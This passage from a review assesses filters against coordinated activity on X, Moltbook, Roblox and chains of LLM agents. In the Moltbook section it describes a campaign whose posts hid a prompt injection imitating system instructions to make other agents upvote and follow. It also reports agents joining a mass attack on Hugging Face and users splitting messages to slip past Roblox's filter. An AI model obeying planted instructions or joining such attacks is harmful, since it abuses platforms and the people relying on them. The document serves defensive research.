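Elmas and colleagues conclude that detecting coordination is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence that it is not sufficient is strong, and it applies to structural filters as much as to the researchers' own method. A filter that blocked all 191 widely shared posts because coordinated groups were spreading them would have had a precision of about 6%, since only 12 were misleading by the study's standard. It would have blocked religious greetings and peace messages along with the hospital claim. A separate rule against pasted text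 would have caught the Quaker appeal.

It is harder to show that detecting coordination was necessary, because the researchers looked for misleading posts only within coordinated groups. A fact-checker might have found the same 12 posts by starting with the most popular claims about the war. Detecting coordination was still useful, because it narrowed 4.5 million posts to 191 that someone could examine.

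Checking claims wouldn't help against true messages like those about Supplier B. Elmas and colleagues say they would need more evidence about the accounts to distinguish open campaigning from inauthentic activity.

### Floods of posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style site for AI agents. People write the agents' instructions and can also post through the agents' accounts. *When Agents Talk* (Cheong, Davis et al., 2026), a study from the security company 10a Labs, covers 228,684 posts collected from about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model labeled each post benign or not benign, then sorted the non-benign posts by type of harm.

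| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.7% |
| Toxic (harassment, hostility toward a group) | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative (false authority, urgency, covert pressure) | 29,449 | 12.9% |
| Malicious (scams, theft of passwords or keys, harmful commands) | 3,378 | 1.5% |
| Not benign, type missing | 513 | 0.2% |

The 10a Labs team warns that the manipulative label may be too broad. When staff reviewed about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often on this label, though the paper gives no error rate. The category includes anti-human rhetoric, which some agents may use as a joke or as part of an assigned personality. Manipulative posts make up 70% of everything the model labeled harmful, so if half of those labels were wrong, the study's headline harmful share would fall from 18.3% to 11.8%. A developer who adds a manipulation category to a guard may well face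 the same problem.

The team also found two posting campaigns on 31 January 2026, both from the same two accounts, which one person probably controlled. The first had 5,295 posts that offered "Karma for Karma" (karma is the site's approval score) and called for an end to humans. Of these, 4,999 appeared within one minute. The second had 1,884 posts with a friendly greeting and a hidden prompt injection, which imitated system instructions to get other agents to upvote and follow. It peaked at 1,018 posts in a minute and continued in smaller bursts for more than three hours.

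A cap on posts per account would have stopped almost all of this, whatever the posts contained. A guard trained to detect prompt injection might have caught the second campaign from a single post. It is less clear whether a guard would have caught the first, since it could classify the slogan as hostile or as harmless nonsense. The 10a Labs team didn't test any filter on these posts or measure whether other agents followed the hidden instructions. The campaigns also took place before Moltbook introduced a test to keep out people posing as agents.

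These campaigns show that extreme bursts occur on a live platform, but not how common they are among campaigns. A campaign that publishes thousands of near-identical posts in one minute is among the easiest to find, and a slower one with varied wording might go unnoticed in the same data.

A cap on each account's posts could have sharply reduced one malicious cluster, a trading-signal scam with about 207 posts from two accounts. It would have missed another cluster, which linked to cryptocurrency scams, because its roughly 112 posts came from 112 accounts, one post each. This second cluster resembles the supplier example, except that a content filter could detect the scam links. The study doesn't establish whether the 112 accounts had a common operator.

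Agents can also coordinate on a large scale when their developer intends to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes how about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it made this judgment after the event, and the claim supports no conclusion about what content classifiers catch.

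### The chat filter on Roblox

Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage players, checks chat messages before other players see them and replaces unsafe parts with hash signs. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded the chat windows of four popular games and converted the video into about 2.04 million lines of text from 105,214 users. The filter had masked part of 88,273 lines, or 4.3%. Because the recordings show chat only after filtering, they are a rare independent record of what a deployed message filter lets through.

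The best estimate comes from a random sample that two people labeled by hand. They divided the chat into 50-line conversations and judged 287 of 1,967 English conversations unsafe (14.6%). Sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 16%. If each unsafe conversation had only one unsafe line, only 0.3% of lines would be unsafe, so how bad the filter looks depends heavily on whether conversations or lines are counted.

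The definition of "unsafe" adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. The researchers' prompt for language models treats mild profanity and naming an account on another platform as unsafe, and the hand labels presumably follow a similar standard. The 14.6% therefore includes both ordinary swearing and serious cases, such as adults or older players who appear to be grooming children. Kaushik and colleagues found many examples of both but don't give a reliable rate for each type of harm.

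Kaushik and colleagues searched the full dataset with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model rather than the safeguard version. On the hand-labeled sample, it found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 32% of those it flagged were unsafe, which implies a false positive rate of about 26%. The paper gives two totals, 5,208 and 7,254, for the conversations the model confidently flagged. The researchers describe their findings as a lower bound because the model missed unsafe conversations. That is reasonable for the cases people confirmed, but the model's raw counts also include many false alarms and could be too high.

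The model's results are relevant to the proposal to give a guard more context. The model received 50 lines at a time and still made many errors, although the text was difficult because it contained slang, spelling mistakes and faults from the video conversion.

Nobody can calculate the recall or false positive rate of Roblox's own filter from these data. The hash signs hide what it removed, so researchers can't tell how many masked lines were harmful.

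Kaushik and colleagues also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had masked. Many tried again with altered wording or divided a message across several lines, so no single line contained the whole meaning. One person can thus exploit message-by-message checks much as a group can. The researchers chose users with repeated masked messages, so the sample can't show how common this is. They recommend that Roblox judge conversations instead of single lines and reserve slower, more thorough checks for users with many masked messages. The second proposal would combine a structural rule with a classifier, since a count of past violations would determine whose messages get closer attention.

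### Campaign comments in a chain of agents

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, showed LLM agents real comments that people had posted on the social network Threads about Taiwan's 2025 recall votes. In those votes, voters decided whether to remove 31 legislators and one mayor. The researchers chose which comments the agents saw, so the experiment doesn't depend on whether the commenters had coordinated with each other.

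For each of the 32 officials, a chain of three agents judged in turn whether voters should remove the official. All three agents received background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook posts. The first also received ten comments, 80% of them in favor of removal, and each agent passed its opinion, confidence and reasons to the next. Opinions were on a seven-point scale from −1 (strongly against removal) to +1 (strongly for it), with points 0.33 apart. The table gives the average shift compared with identical chains that received no comments.

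| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments mostly for removal | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 |
| Comments mostly against removal | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 |

Ten comments for removal moved the first agent by about half a step, and 46% of that shift remained at the third agent. Comments against removal had a weaker effect on the first agent, which could be due to chance, but 71% of it remained. Hsu and colleagues attribute the decline to later agents returning partway to the opinion they would have formed from the background material alone. When an agent received an opinion that differed from its own reading, it moved away from that opinion 42% of the time.

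When all three agents saw the comments, the average shift at the second and third agents was 0.032 larger than when only the first agent saw them. The choice of first agent made more difference, since the same comments shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.07. The order of the models had no detectable effect on how much of the shift persisted.

The most effective measure was passing on an agent's opinion and confidence without its reasons. Later agents then departed from their own background-only opinions by an average of 0.021, down from 0.097. Passing on the reasons without the numbers reduced the average only to 0.067. Removing the reasons is a structural defence, because a program can delete that field without reading it. But the program would also delete honest agents' reasons, and Hsu and colleagues didn't measure how much accuracy a team would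 lose.

They didn't test a guard either, but their transcripts suggest that one placed between agents would have had little to detect. Only 4.9% of the agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, according to a GPT-4.1 judge. The agents that repeated none still shifted by an average of 0.147. Their reasons were more negative in tone than those of agents that had seen no comments, but Llama Guard's standard policy doesn't prohibit a slightly more negative assessment of a politician.

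Filtering the comments by content might do more. Ten comments with an extreme tone shifted the first agent by 0.205, compared with 0.104 for ten mild ones. Tone therefore affected how strongly comments influenced an agent, although it was a poor guide to misleading groups on X. Fifty comments moved the first agent less than ten did, and a hundred moved it about as much as ten. A cap that reduced a hundred comments to ten would probably have given little protection here, although the result covers only three models and one political issue. In the simulated discussions by He and colleagues, by contrast, adding more agents increased their influence.
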